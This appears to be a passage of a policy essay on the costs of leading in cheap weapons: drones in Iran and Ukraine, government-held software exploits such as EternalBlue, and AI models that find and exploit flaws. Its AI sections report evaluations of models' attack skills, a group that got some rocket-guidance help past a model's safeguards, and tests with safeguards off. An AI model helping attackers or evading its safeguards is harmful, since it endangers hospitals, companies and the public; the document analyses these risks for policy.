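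The war with Iran showed that stopping drones can cost a defender far more than launching them costs the attacker. The Washington Institute, a Middle East think tank, estimates that Iran and its allied militias launched about 4,400 one-way drones before the ceasefire of 7 April 2026, mostly in the first three weeks. Long War Journal's *Iran’s war against regional states* counts 2,256 aimed at the United Arab Emirates alone. By 4 March the Emirates had shot down 876 of the 941 drones they had detected, or 93 per cent, according to Military Times' *Iran can still fire drones and missiles* (2026). The same article quotes an estimate that Gulf states spent $20 to $28 on defence for every dollar Iran spent on drones. At $35,000 each, all 4,400 drones would have cost about $154 million, the price of fewer than forty Patriot missiles.

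CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* concludes that Iran used the drones more to disrupt infrastructure and use up expensive interceptors than to cause direct military damage. One drone still killed six American service members. Lockheed, which makes Patriot interceptors, built only about 600 in 2025, and the United States asked Ukraine for help with its defences.

In Ukraine, where both sides have thousands of such drones, the advantage keeps shifting between them. CSIS reports that Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77 per cent in February 2024 to 97 per cent that May, which led Russia to redesign its antennas. When cheap interceptors began catching the propeller drones, Russia started producing jet-powered ones, a change described in *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month* (Aris, 2026). The new models can reach about 500 kilometres an hour, roughly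 twice the speed of the old ones.

Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October 2026, and Ukrainian forces destroyed 4,859, or 75 per cent, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). They stopped 89 per cent of the propeller drones but only 66 per cent of the jets, so about three in five of the drones were jets, and a jet was three times as likely to get through. Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) counted 3,065 strike drones in December 2025, plus about 2,000 decoys, so Russia seems to have roughly doubled its attacks in ten months. But the defence is improving again. In the last full week of November, Ukraine reported shooting down 77 per cent of the jets and 91 per cent of other drones, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down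 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). These are the Ukrainian military's claims about its own success, though they are consistent with Russia's decision to rebuild the drone.

Russia has gained from the Shahed, but it now faces a similar weapon. Ukraine had few long-range missiles when the war began, and cheap drones gave it a way to hit refineries and factories far inside Russia. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) counts over 122,000 Ukrainian drones that the Russian defence ministry claims to have shot down in the first eleven months of 2026, with the daily average rising from 118 at the start of the year to more than 500 in November. On the night before 16 November the ministry claimed 1,336, which PBS News' *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026) called the most since the invasion began, and the next night it claimed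 1,441. These figures may be exaggerated, but Russia's size, which usually protects it, gives Ukraine more places to attack.

Once both sides have cheap drones, it is therefore unclear whether Russia gains on balance, and the United States probably still loses. Like Britain in 1917, the United States has many valuable targets within reach of a cheap weapon, including air bases, radars, tankers and its allies' oil terminals, while its enemies have fewer targets that only a cheap drone could reach. The balance could shift, as it did for submarines. Jet engines, stronger airframes, and better antennas and cameras all raise the price of drones, and a contest to build and redesign the most drones may come to favour the states with the most industry. Russia, for example, has made more use of the Shahed than Iran, which invented it.

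### Whether American drones led to the cheap ones

The Shahed-136's design gives little support to the idea that the United States brought about the Shahed by arming the Predator, as Brennan's worry about precedent might suggest if it extends to drones in general. The Shahed-136 needs no satellite link or distant crew, and by one account its shape comes from a German anti-radar drone of the 1980s. Iran was already flying simple drones over Iraqi lines in that decade, before the Predator existed. It also had its own reason to want a cheap substitute for bombers, since sanctions had kept it from replacing an air force that dated largely from before the 1979 revolution.

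The parts came mostly from civilian markets. The original engine was an Iranian copy of one made by the German firm Limbach, and Russia later switched to Chinese copies. CSIS (2025) finds that the Russian drones depend on Western electronics and Chinese components. Their communications equipment has included ZTE modems, mobile phone SIM cards and the Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists.

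The most important American contribution to the spread of long-range drones may have been satellite navigation. The United States built GPS for its own forces and then opened it to civilians. In 2000 it stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal. Cheap receivers spread to cars and phones, and countries that could not have launched their own satellites could hit a building a thousand kilometres away. Almost nobody would have given up civilian GPS to prevent this.

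One line of Iranian drones clearly owes a good deal to American ones, because Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011 and later showed what it said were copies. Years of American strikes may also have persuaded Iran's government to spend more on drones of all kinds, much as Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to speed up work on the bomb. Nobody has produced Iranian documents that would settle whether they did. But the Shahed is so simple to build that an American decision not to arm the Predator would probably have delayed it by a year or two at most.

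The same question applies to LUCAS on a smaller scale, because other armed forces can come to want a weapon once the United States has it. In the 1890s the Royal Navy avoided endorsing submarines so as not to encourage other navies to want them. By the time LUCAS flew, however, Russia had been launching Shaheds for more than three years, and China had shown its own version, the Feilong-300D, at an air show in 2024.

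## Whether the leader can protect itself in time: software exploits

A government can stop some of its rivals' software exploits from working, which a navy cannot do with rival submarines. If the government finds a flaw in a widely used program, it can tell the company that makes the program. The company then writes a fix, called a patch, and exploits that depend on the flaw fail on every computer that installs it. The government loses its own exploit too. In the worked calculation, a leader that used its lead to halve its later losses did far better than one that made no preparations. With exploits, that protection can require little more than a message to a software company. American agencies have sometimes chosen to keep a flaw and use it, and other groups have obtained several of their exploits.

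### Stuxnet and Saudi Aramco

Most researchers attribute the Stuxnet worm to the United States and Israel. It used four zero-day flaws in Windows and damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably wrecking about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 in late 2009 and early 2010. It also spread far beyond the plant. A Belarusian security firm found it in June 2010, and by September it had infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. It did little harm elsewhere because its makers had designed it to act only on equipment arranged like that at Natanz. Microsoft had patched all four flaws by the end of 2010.

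At least two of the four flaws were not secret when Stuxnet used them. The security firm Symantec later found that criminals had exploited one in 2008, and a security magazine had described another in April 2009. Microsoft missed both, so a government that kept these flaws to itself also left its own citizens exposed to criminals who already knew about them.

On 15 August 2012 attackers wiped some 30,000 office computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and replaced their files with part of a picture of a burning American flag. Oil production continued because it ran on a separate network. American officials blamed Iran. An NSA memo from April 2013, which The Intercept later published, noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack in April 2012 and Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". The memo also described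 Iranian attacks on American banks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The program that hit Aramco was crude and used none of Stuxnet's exploits. Iran had copied the idea of destroying things through a computer network, and Microsoft's patches could not protect against that. It is hard to say how much Stuxnet hastened the attack. Iranian hackers were attacking foreign websites by 2009, but the attacks on Iran's nuclear plant and oil industry gave its government a strong reason to spend more on hacking.

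### EternalBlue

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, used an exploit called EternalBlue for more than five years, former employees told the *Washington Post*. It worked against almost every version of Windows, and one former employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Nobody has publicly shown who the group was or how it got the tools. The NSA warned Microsoft before the group published EternalBlue, so Microsoft was able to release a patch a month before the leak.

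| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. Estimates of the damage range from $4 billion to $8 billion. Britain's health service cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost at £92 million. WannaCry spread so widely mainly because it used EternalBlue. Symantec found that an almost identical version, which spread by other means, had infected only a few organisations in the preceding months.

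NotPetya came from Russian military intelligence, which hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data, and it soon spread beyond Ukraine. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million, and the American companies Merck, FedEx and Mondelez together lost nearly $1.5 billion.

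EternalBlue did not cause all of this damage. NotPetya also stole passwords and used them to reach computers that had the patch, so it would have done a lot of harm without the NSA's exploit. The exploit also gave the NSA five years of intelligence, which nobody outside the government can value. Most of the harm fell on Ukrainians, hospital patients and companies that had no say in whether the NSA kept the flaw secret, much as the harm from cheap drones fell on people outside the states that first built them.

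### Copies made before the leak

Two security firms later found that Chinese hackers had American tools well before the Shadow Brokers published any. Symantec reported in 2019 that a group it calls Buckeye, which other researchers link to China, was using a version of an NSA tool by March 2016, against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tool after seeing it used in an attack. In 2021 the Israeli firm Check Point described a Chinese copy of another American exploit. The hackers apparently made the copy in 2014 and used it from 2015. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed the underlying flaw after the defence company Lockheed Martin reported it, so the hackers may have been using the copy against an American target.

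If Symantec and Check Point are right, using an exploit against a capable rival can give the rival a copy, as losing a stealth aircraft over Serbia gave rivals its wreckage. But a rival needs factories and years of work to make much use of wreckage, while a hacker can use a copied exploit almost at once. The NSA seems not to have known that Chinese hackers had its tools, so it would have had no special reason to tell Microsoft about the flaws those tools exploited.

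### The iPhone tools

In October 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian who had run Trenchant, the hacking-tools division of the American defence company L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted that over three years he took eight components of exploits that his employer meant to sell only to the American government and select allies. He sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency, under contracts that included follow-on support. The company lost $35 million, and the court ordered Williams to give up $1.3 million. The US Treasury, quoted by the government-technology news site MeriTalk, says the broker, Operation Zero, resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. The journalist Kim Zetter, in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*,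 reports his lawyers' claim that he sold only the tools he thought least likely to do harm, but he could not control how they were used after the sale.

An iPhone exploit kit called Coruna passed between users in a similar way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits that together could break into iPhones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google's researchers saw three users in 2025: a customer of a surveillance company in February, a suspected Russian espionage group targeting Ukrainians in the summer, and criminals in China stealing cryptocurrency by the end of the year. The researchers could not tell how the kit had changed hands, but suspected a market for second-hand exploits.

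Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit, in a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded that Williams, the employee who sold exploits to Russia, was probably the source of the leak. Williams began stealing in 2022, and the second known user of the kit was probably Russian, which is consistent with that conclusion. But Lawfare points out that prosecutors have not said which exploits he sold, and Google first saw the kit in use by a surveillance company's customer, so the link is plausible but unproven. Either way, the kit spread within months, whereas the Shahed drone took about three years to get from the Houthis to Russia, and it ended up with criminals who could not have built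 it themselves.

### How long a flaw stays secret

A government that keeps a software flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group built between 2002 and 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between the group finding a flaw and the flaw becoming public. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the stockpile. None of the characteristics studied predicted how long a flaw would last, so an agency cannot choose to keep only the durable ones.

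Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher figure from software makers' records. They examined more than 2,600 reported flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often two separate parties had reported the same one. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, ranging from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android. For example, Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unreported for years until two teams found it within days of each other.

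The studies counted different things, so their figures conflict less than they seem to. Ablon and Bogart's flaws came from professionals who wanted ones that others would miss. Herr and colleagues' came largely from people reporting to the same few companies, often for a reward, and many of those people were probably searching the same places. The time periods also differ, since Ablon and Bogart's figure is a yearly rate. In Herr and colleagues' study, more than 60 per cent of the repeat finds in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so the 12.7 per cent figure can't simply be multiplied by the number of years a government keeps a flaw.

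Both studies miss anyone who finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, because Ablon and Bogart count a flaw as found only when it becomes public, and Herr and colleagues count only people who report to the maker. That includes foreign intelligence agencies, which the government most needs to worry about. As a small check, Herr and colleagues looked at five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak, one of which someone else had already found and used. That would be a rate of 20 per cent, but they warn against relying on it because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock leaked.

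In the first version of *Taking Stock*, Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government was keeping might explain up to a third of the zero-days that defenders catch in use each year. The revised version drops the section on intelligence agencies and corrects the data, because some apparent repeats were automatic reports or came from the same person. The one-third figure is therefore unreliable.

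There is little later data, but a newer RAND study found that flaws lasted an average of 1,115 days in business IT infrastructure and 1,078 days in similar equipment elsewhere. Both figures are about three years, well under half the earlier average. The study probably understates how long flaws last, because it used public records, which omit flaws that are still secret. AI systems that find flaws should shorten these life spans and raise the rediscovery rates, because they let many more people search the same code.

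At the RAND rate, a government that keeps a flaw for five years has a 25 per cent chance that someone else will find and publish it. The persistence in Axelrod and Iliev's timing rule would then be about 0.94 a year, which favours waiting. But their rule also covers theft and leaks, which neither study measured. If those added a hypothetical 5 per cent a year, the five-year risk would rise to 42 per cent.

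### How the United States decides

The American government has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the interests that each agency has at stake. The government kept the rules secret until lawsuits and leaks made some of them public. In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House released a 14-page charter (Security Today, *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency*, 2017). The National Security Council, the president's security staff, oversees the process (Defense Daily, *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*).

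Under the charter, an agency that learns of a flaw that is neither public nor fixed submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest. If they disagree with the recommendation, a review board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. The board includes the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, but also the departments of Commerce, Energy, State, Treasury and Homeland Security. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the maker within seven working days. If the board decides to keep it secret, it reviews the decision each year.

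The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage a rival could do with the flaw, how likely rivals are to find it, and whether the maker could fix it and users would install the fix. It weighs these against what the flaw is worth to spies, police and the military, and whether they could get the same information another way. It also considers the effects on American companies and relations with allies. These factors are close to the quantities in the worked calculation, but the board has to judge them in a few days for one flaw at a time.

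The government has released little about the results. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. Critics replied that the figure did not show how serious the other flaws were, or whether the agency had used the 91 per cent before disclosing them. According to a later official report, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that officials had reviewed in an earlier year and chosen to keep secret. The report did not include the number of flaws the government was still keeping, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it discloses.

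Some flaws never reach the board, because the charter exempts those the government holds under agreements with foreign partners or sellers. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of a man who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency that wants to avoid the board therefore has a reason to buy access to a phone without asking how the method works.

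In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argued that the process has to change because AI is about to find a large number of previously unknown flaws. Daniel ran the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, so he has no obvious reason to belittle it. The government's main new step in 2026 was Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that brings AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure together to find and fix flaws. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the Treasury had to consult the director of the NSA, among other officials, when setting it up. Gold Eagle's stated job is to get flaws fixed, and it does not decide which ones the government may keep. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), outside experts said the official promises were overblown, though the clearinghouse might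 help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Whether to keep any

Ablon and Bogart's figures support keeping at least some exploits. Suppose an agency has 100 flaws and outsiders will find six of them this year. It cannot tell which six, so it would have to disclose all 100 to be sure of protecting the public from them. Its rivals would then patch their own computers and keep whatever flaws they had found. In Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, RAND's researchers say that disclosing a flaw adversaries don't know about gives them an advantage, so stockpiling it would be the better choice. If adversaries probably do know about it, the agency loses little by disclosing it and protects people at home.

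Those who want more disclosure can accept the arithmetic on rediscovery and still object. Rediscovery removes a few flaws from a stockpile at a time, but a theft can take all of them at once, as the Shadow Brokers showed. Most leaked exploits do little damage, but one like EternalBlue can cost billions of dollars. After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and called on governments to report flaws instead of hoarding them.

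Defenders of the NSA point out that Microsoft released a patch before WannaCry and that victims had failed to install it. But if the NSA had disclosed the flaw in 2012, people would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months, and most computers sold in those years would have come with it. The better defence is that, by disclosing the flaw, the NSA would have lost five years of intelligence from one of its most productive tools.

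The case for keeping a flaw secret seems strongest when few people at home use the software and a rival's government uses it a lot. It is weakest for Windows, iPhones and anything else that a leading state's own hospitals, banks and factories depend on. But spies value these flaws most, since their targets use the same products. A sensible rule would be to keep such flaws only briefly and for particular operations, and to disclose them all as soon as there is a real sign of a break-in. The NSA's best opportunity to disclose the flaw behind EternalBlue came in August 2016, when the Shadow Brokers first appeared. The patch came seven months later, though it is not public when the agency learned that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools.

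### The wait for the patch

A patch protects only the computers that have it. Hospitals put off updates because they cannot easily switch off machines that patients depend on, and some old equipment runs software that its maker no longer supports. Microsoft stopped issuing free patches for Windows XP in 2014 and released an emergency one only after the WannaCry attack had started. Old flaws can therefore stay useful to attackers for years. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found that about a quarter of the users who encountered any exploit in 2016 encountered one for a flaw that Stuxnet had used and Microsoft had patched six years earlier.

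Phones are easier to update than hospital equipment, but attacks on them also continued after a fix was available. Apple fixed the flaw that the Coruna kit used against its newest targets on 22 January 2024. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *An Instagram ad was all it took* that almost three years later, criminals were still using Coruna and a second kit, DarkSword, on iPhones that their owners had not updated. In one case, the attack began when an advertisement loaded while someone was scrolling through Instagram. The security firm iVerify, whose report Pogorelec summarises, found signs of spyware in nearly one in 900 iPhone scans run by its consumer users. According to AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026), criminal attacks made up most of the firm's detections. People who scan their phones for spyware may be more worried than most, so the rate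 among all iPhones is probably lower.

Publicity can speed up attacks as well as repairs. Researchers described DarkSword in March 2026, and within a week anyone could adapt a newer version posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has long given makers 90 days before it publishes what it found. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that the team will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws soon. It pressures companies to write patches faster, but hospitals and phone owners still have to install them.

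## AI models that can attack computer systems

A software company can stop an exploit by patching the flaw behind it, but patching doesn't stop an AI model that finds flaws and writes exploits, because the model's owner can set it to look for another flaw. Several such models appeared in 2026. Private companies made them, partly by training them to be good at programming in general, and largely decided who could use them.

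### What happened in 2026

On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), it gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in their own products. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), Willison agreed with the decision to limit access.

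In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on an imitation company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies best to small and badly protected organisations.

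The size of the jump depends on the skill measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more mainly because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that moves data between computers.

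On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had lasted nine weeks. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone would be able to download its parameters and run it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks and let selected security firms use it first.

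On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. They used familiar methods but could now work faster, more cheaply and for longer. The centre judged that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

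Governments rarely discuss their own attacks, so the public record of state use is thin. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the defence contractor Booz Allen, relays reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in one Asian country by mid-August. It concludes that the United States must build "cyber overmatch", but Booz Allen sells such work. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine these abilities to responsible users. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary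 framework includes cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The lead here is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that attacks about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI ran few of these and trusts them less.

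Test results for GLM-5.3 differ slightly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside its control. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so it had a reason to stress the danger. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's combined index and estimated a slightly larger gap between open-weight and leading models. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete only 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), but this was still the best result it had recorded for an open model. Z.ai's headline figure, 84.5 per cent on a test called CyberGym, is a poor measure of the gap because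 Epoch AI had already found that the leading models were close to the highest score that test allows.

The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), found that an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI performed about as well as Anthropic's strongest model of June. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Closed model it roughly matches | Gap | Tested by |
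|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI, short tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | under 7 months | AISI, long attacks |
| GLM-5.3 | late August 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 5 months | Fasano and colleagues |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 5 months | AISI |

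Closed models have meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it on every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model had always failed.

A five-month lead is very short compared with the leads states have held in submarines or atomic bombs, and shorter than the time many organisations take to replace old software. But the length of the lead does not show how much the American releases sped up the Chinese companies. That depends on how long the Chinese companies would have needed if the American ones had released nothing, and they had several ways to catch up.

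One way for a rival to catch up is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student's makers need only be able to send the teacher many questions; they do not need its weights. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) thinks distillation is a major reason why the gap between the top American and Chinese models on one popular ranking fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. He cites Stanford researchers who spent $600 in 2023 to get results similar to those of a far more expensive model. That sum leaves out the cost of the base model, which Meta had already trained, so distillation saves a rival much of the work but not all of it.

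Distillation probably explains less of GLM-5.3's skill at hacking. The public never had access to Mythos Preview, and a similar model, with safeguards against this kind of use, went on general sale only two months before Z.ai's announcement. Axios reported that Z.ai had also trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The announcement of Mythos Preview may have mattered more than any release, because it showed that such a model was possible, which Norbert Wiener thought was half the work. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos Preview.

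Theft is another way to catch up. A model's weights are a file, so a thief who copies them has the whole capability at once and needs only enough computing power to run it. Rivals can also release the weights of models they trained themselves. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives each of these channels a yearly rate and adds the rates. If theft had a rate of 0.2 a year, distillation 0.8 and a rival's own release 2, the total would be 3, and an adversary would wait four months on average. Stopping distillation completely would raise the average wait to only about five and a half months. If nobody released open weights, it would rise to a year.

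These rates are invented, but they show why an American company can do little alone to slow the spread if most of it comes through Chinese releases. American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future models, but they cannot recall weights already public. China could do more, and in October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but it exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Under these rules, China would keep its most valuable models from being moved overseas while its companies kept publishing others. Beijing could still use the licences to delay a dangerous release.

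### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI lets attackers and defenders search the same code much more thoroughly. In Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's models of invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when both spend little and the defender when both spend a lot.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search it independently, and each finds the same share of the flaws, p. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, which number 100 × p × (1 − p). That number rises until each side finds half the flaws, and then falls.

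The last column of the table adds slow patching. It assumes that a fifth of computers never install the fixes and that attackers can work out each flaw from its published fix. The average computer then has another 100 × p × 0.2 flaws that attackers can use.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone patches at once | Usable flaws if a fifth never patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 11 |
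| 30% | 21 | 27 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 70% | 21 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

If everyone patches at once, better searching for flaws eventually makes software almost safe. If a fifth of computers stay unpatched, even a nearly perfect search leaves more usable flaws than there were when attackers and defenders each found a tenth of all flaws. The flaws on those computers are now all known ones, which attackers can exploit without being able to find flaws themselves.

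Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders in Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models became widely available. The security firm Palo Alto Networks in effect told Epoch AI's readers that models like Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. Defenders also have their own products' source code and can test fixes before anyone attacks.

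But a fix can also help an attacker. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes changes to its code before it sends them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 these changes and had it build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The whole experiment cost over $100,000, and the attacks on the latest versions also needed an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed. Both browsers now update weekly, which is more often than most software, but the model's fastest success against Firefox took 12 hours.

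The price of attacking matters most for groups that could not previously afford skilled hackers. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, which got less far. Some open models are too large for most people to run themselves. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3, so a small group would have to rent access.

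A group that gains an ability does not always succeed in using it. In September Anthropic reported that people in northern Yemen had used its models to write guidance software for rockets and missiles (quoted in Schneier 2026, *Using AI for Weapons Development*). Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. AI seems to have done some of the work of engineers the group lacked, while building and testing the rocket remained hard. Anthropic could see the work only because its models run on its own computers. If the group had used an open-weight model, probably nobody would have noticed.

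The predicted disasters have not happened so far, but the evidence has shifted. In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had changed. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that a browser exploit harms nobody until someone gets people to visit the malicious page, and that later steps like this still take effort. The British report of a rise in attacks came four weeks later. The timing of the rise fits the release of GLM-5.3, but some of those attackers were using closed models, so open weights cannot explain all of it.

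Once rivals also have these models, the United States will probably lose more from them than it gains for the next few years. It has more to lose than most rivals from attacks on banks, hospitals and companies, many of which are slow to patch their software. Better software could later reverse this, as better escorts did for navies facing submarines, but it would mainly help those who can afford to replace their old systems.

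### Whether defenders can deploy in time

Project Glasswing was a bet that defenders could use their head start before anyone else had a similar model. Commey calculates the chance that such a bet succeeds. The formula uses three quantities:

- μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders turn access into working protection. At μ = 4 a year they take three months on average.
- λ is the rate at which an adversary gets an equivalent model by any route.
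- τ is the length of the window before the company releases the model to everyone.

The defenders succeed only if they finish before the adversary gets a substitute and before the window closes. Of two random events with rates μ and λ, the first happens sooner with probability μ/(μ + λ). The chance that at least one of them happens within the window is 1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ). Multiplying the two gives the chance of a head start:

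μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With μ = 4, a half-year window and Commey's illustrative λ of 0.95, the first part is 0.81 and the second is 0.92, so the chance is 74 per cent. If the adversary is as fast as the defenders (λ = 4), the chance falls to 49 per cent. The table also includes an adversary that needs six months on average, and defenders who need a year, which may be closer to a hospital's pace.

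| Adversary's average time to a substitute | Chance if defenders need 3 months | Chance if defenders need a year |
|---|---|---|
| about 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 74% | 32% |
| 6 months (λ = 2) | 63% | 26% |
| 3 months (λ = 4) | 49% | 18% |

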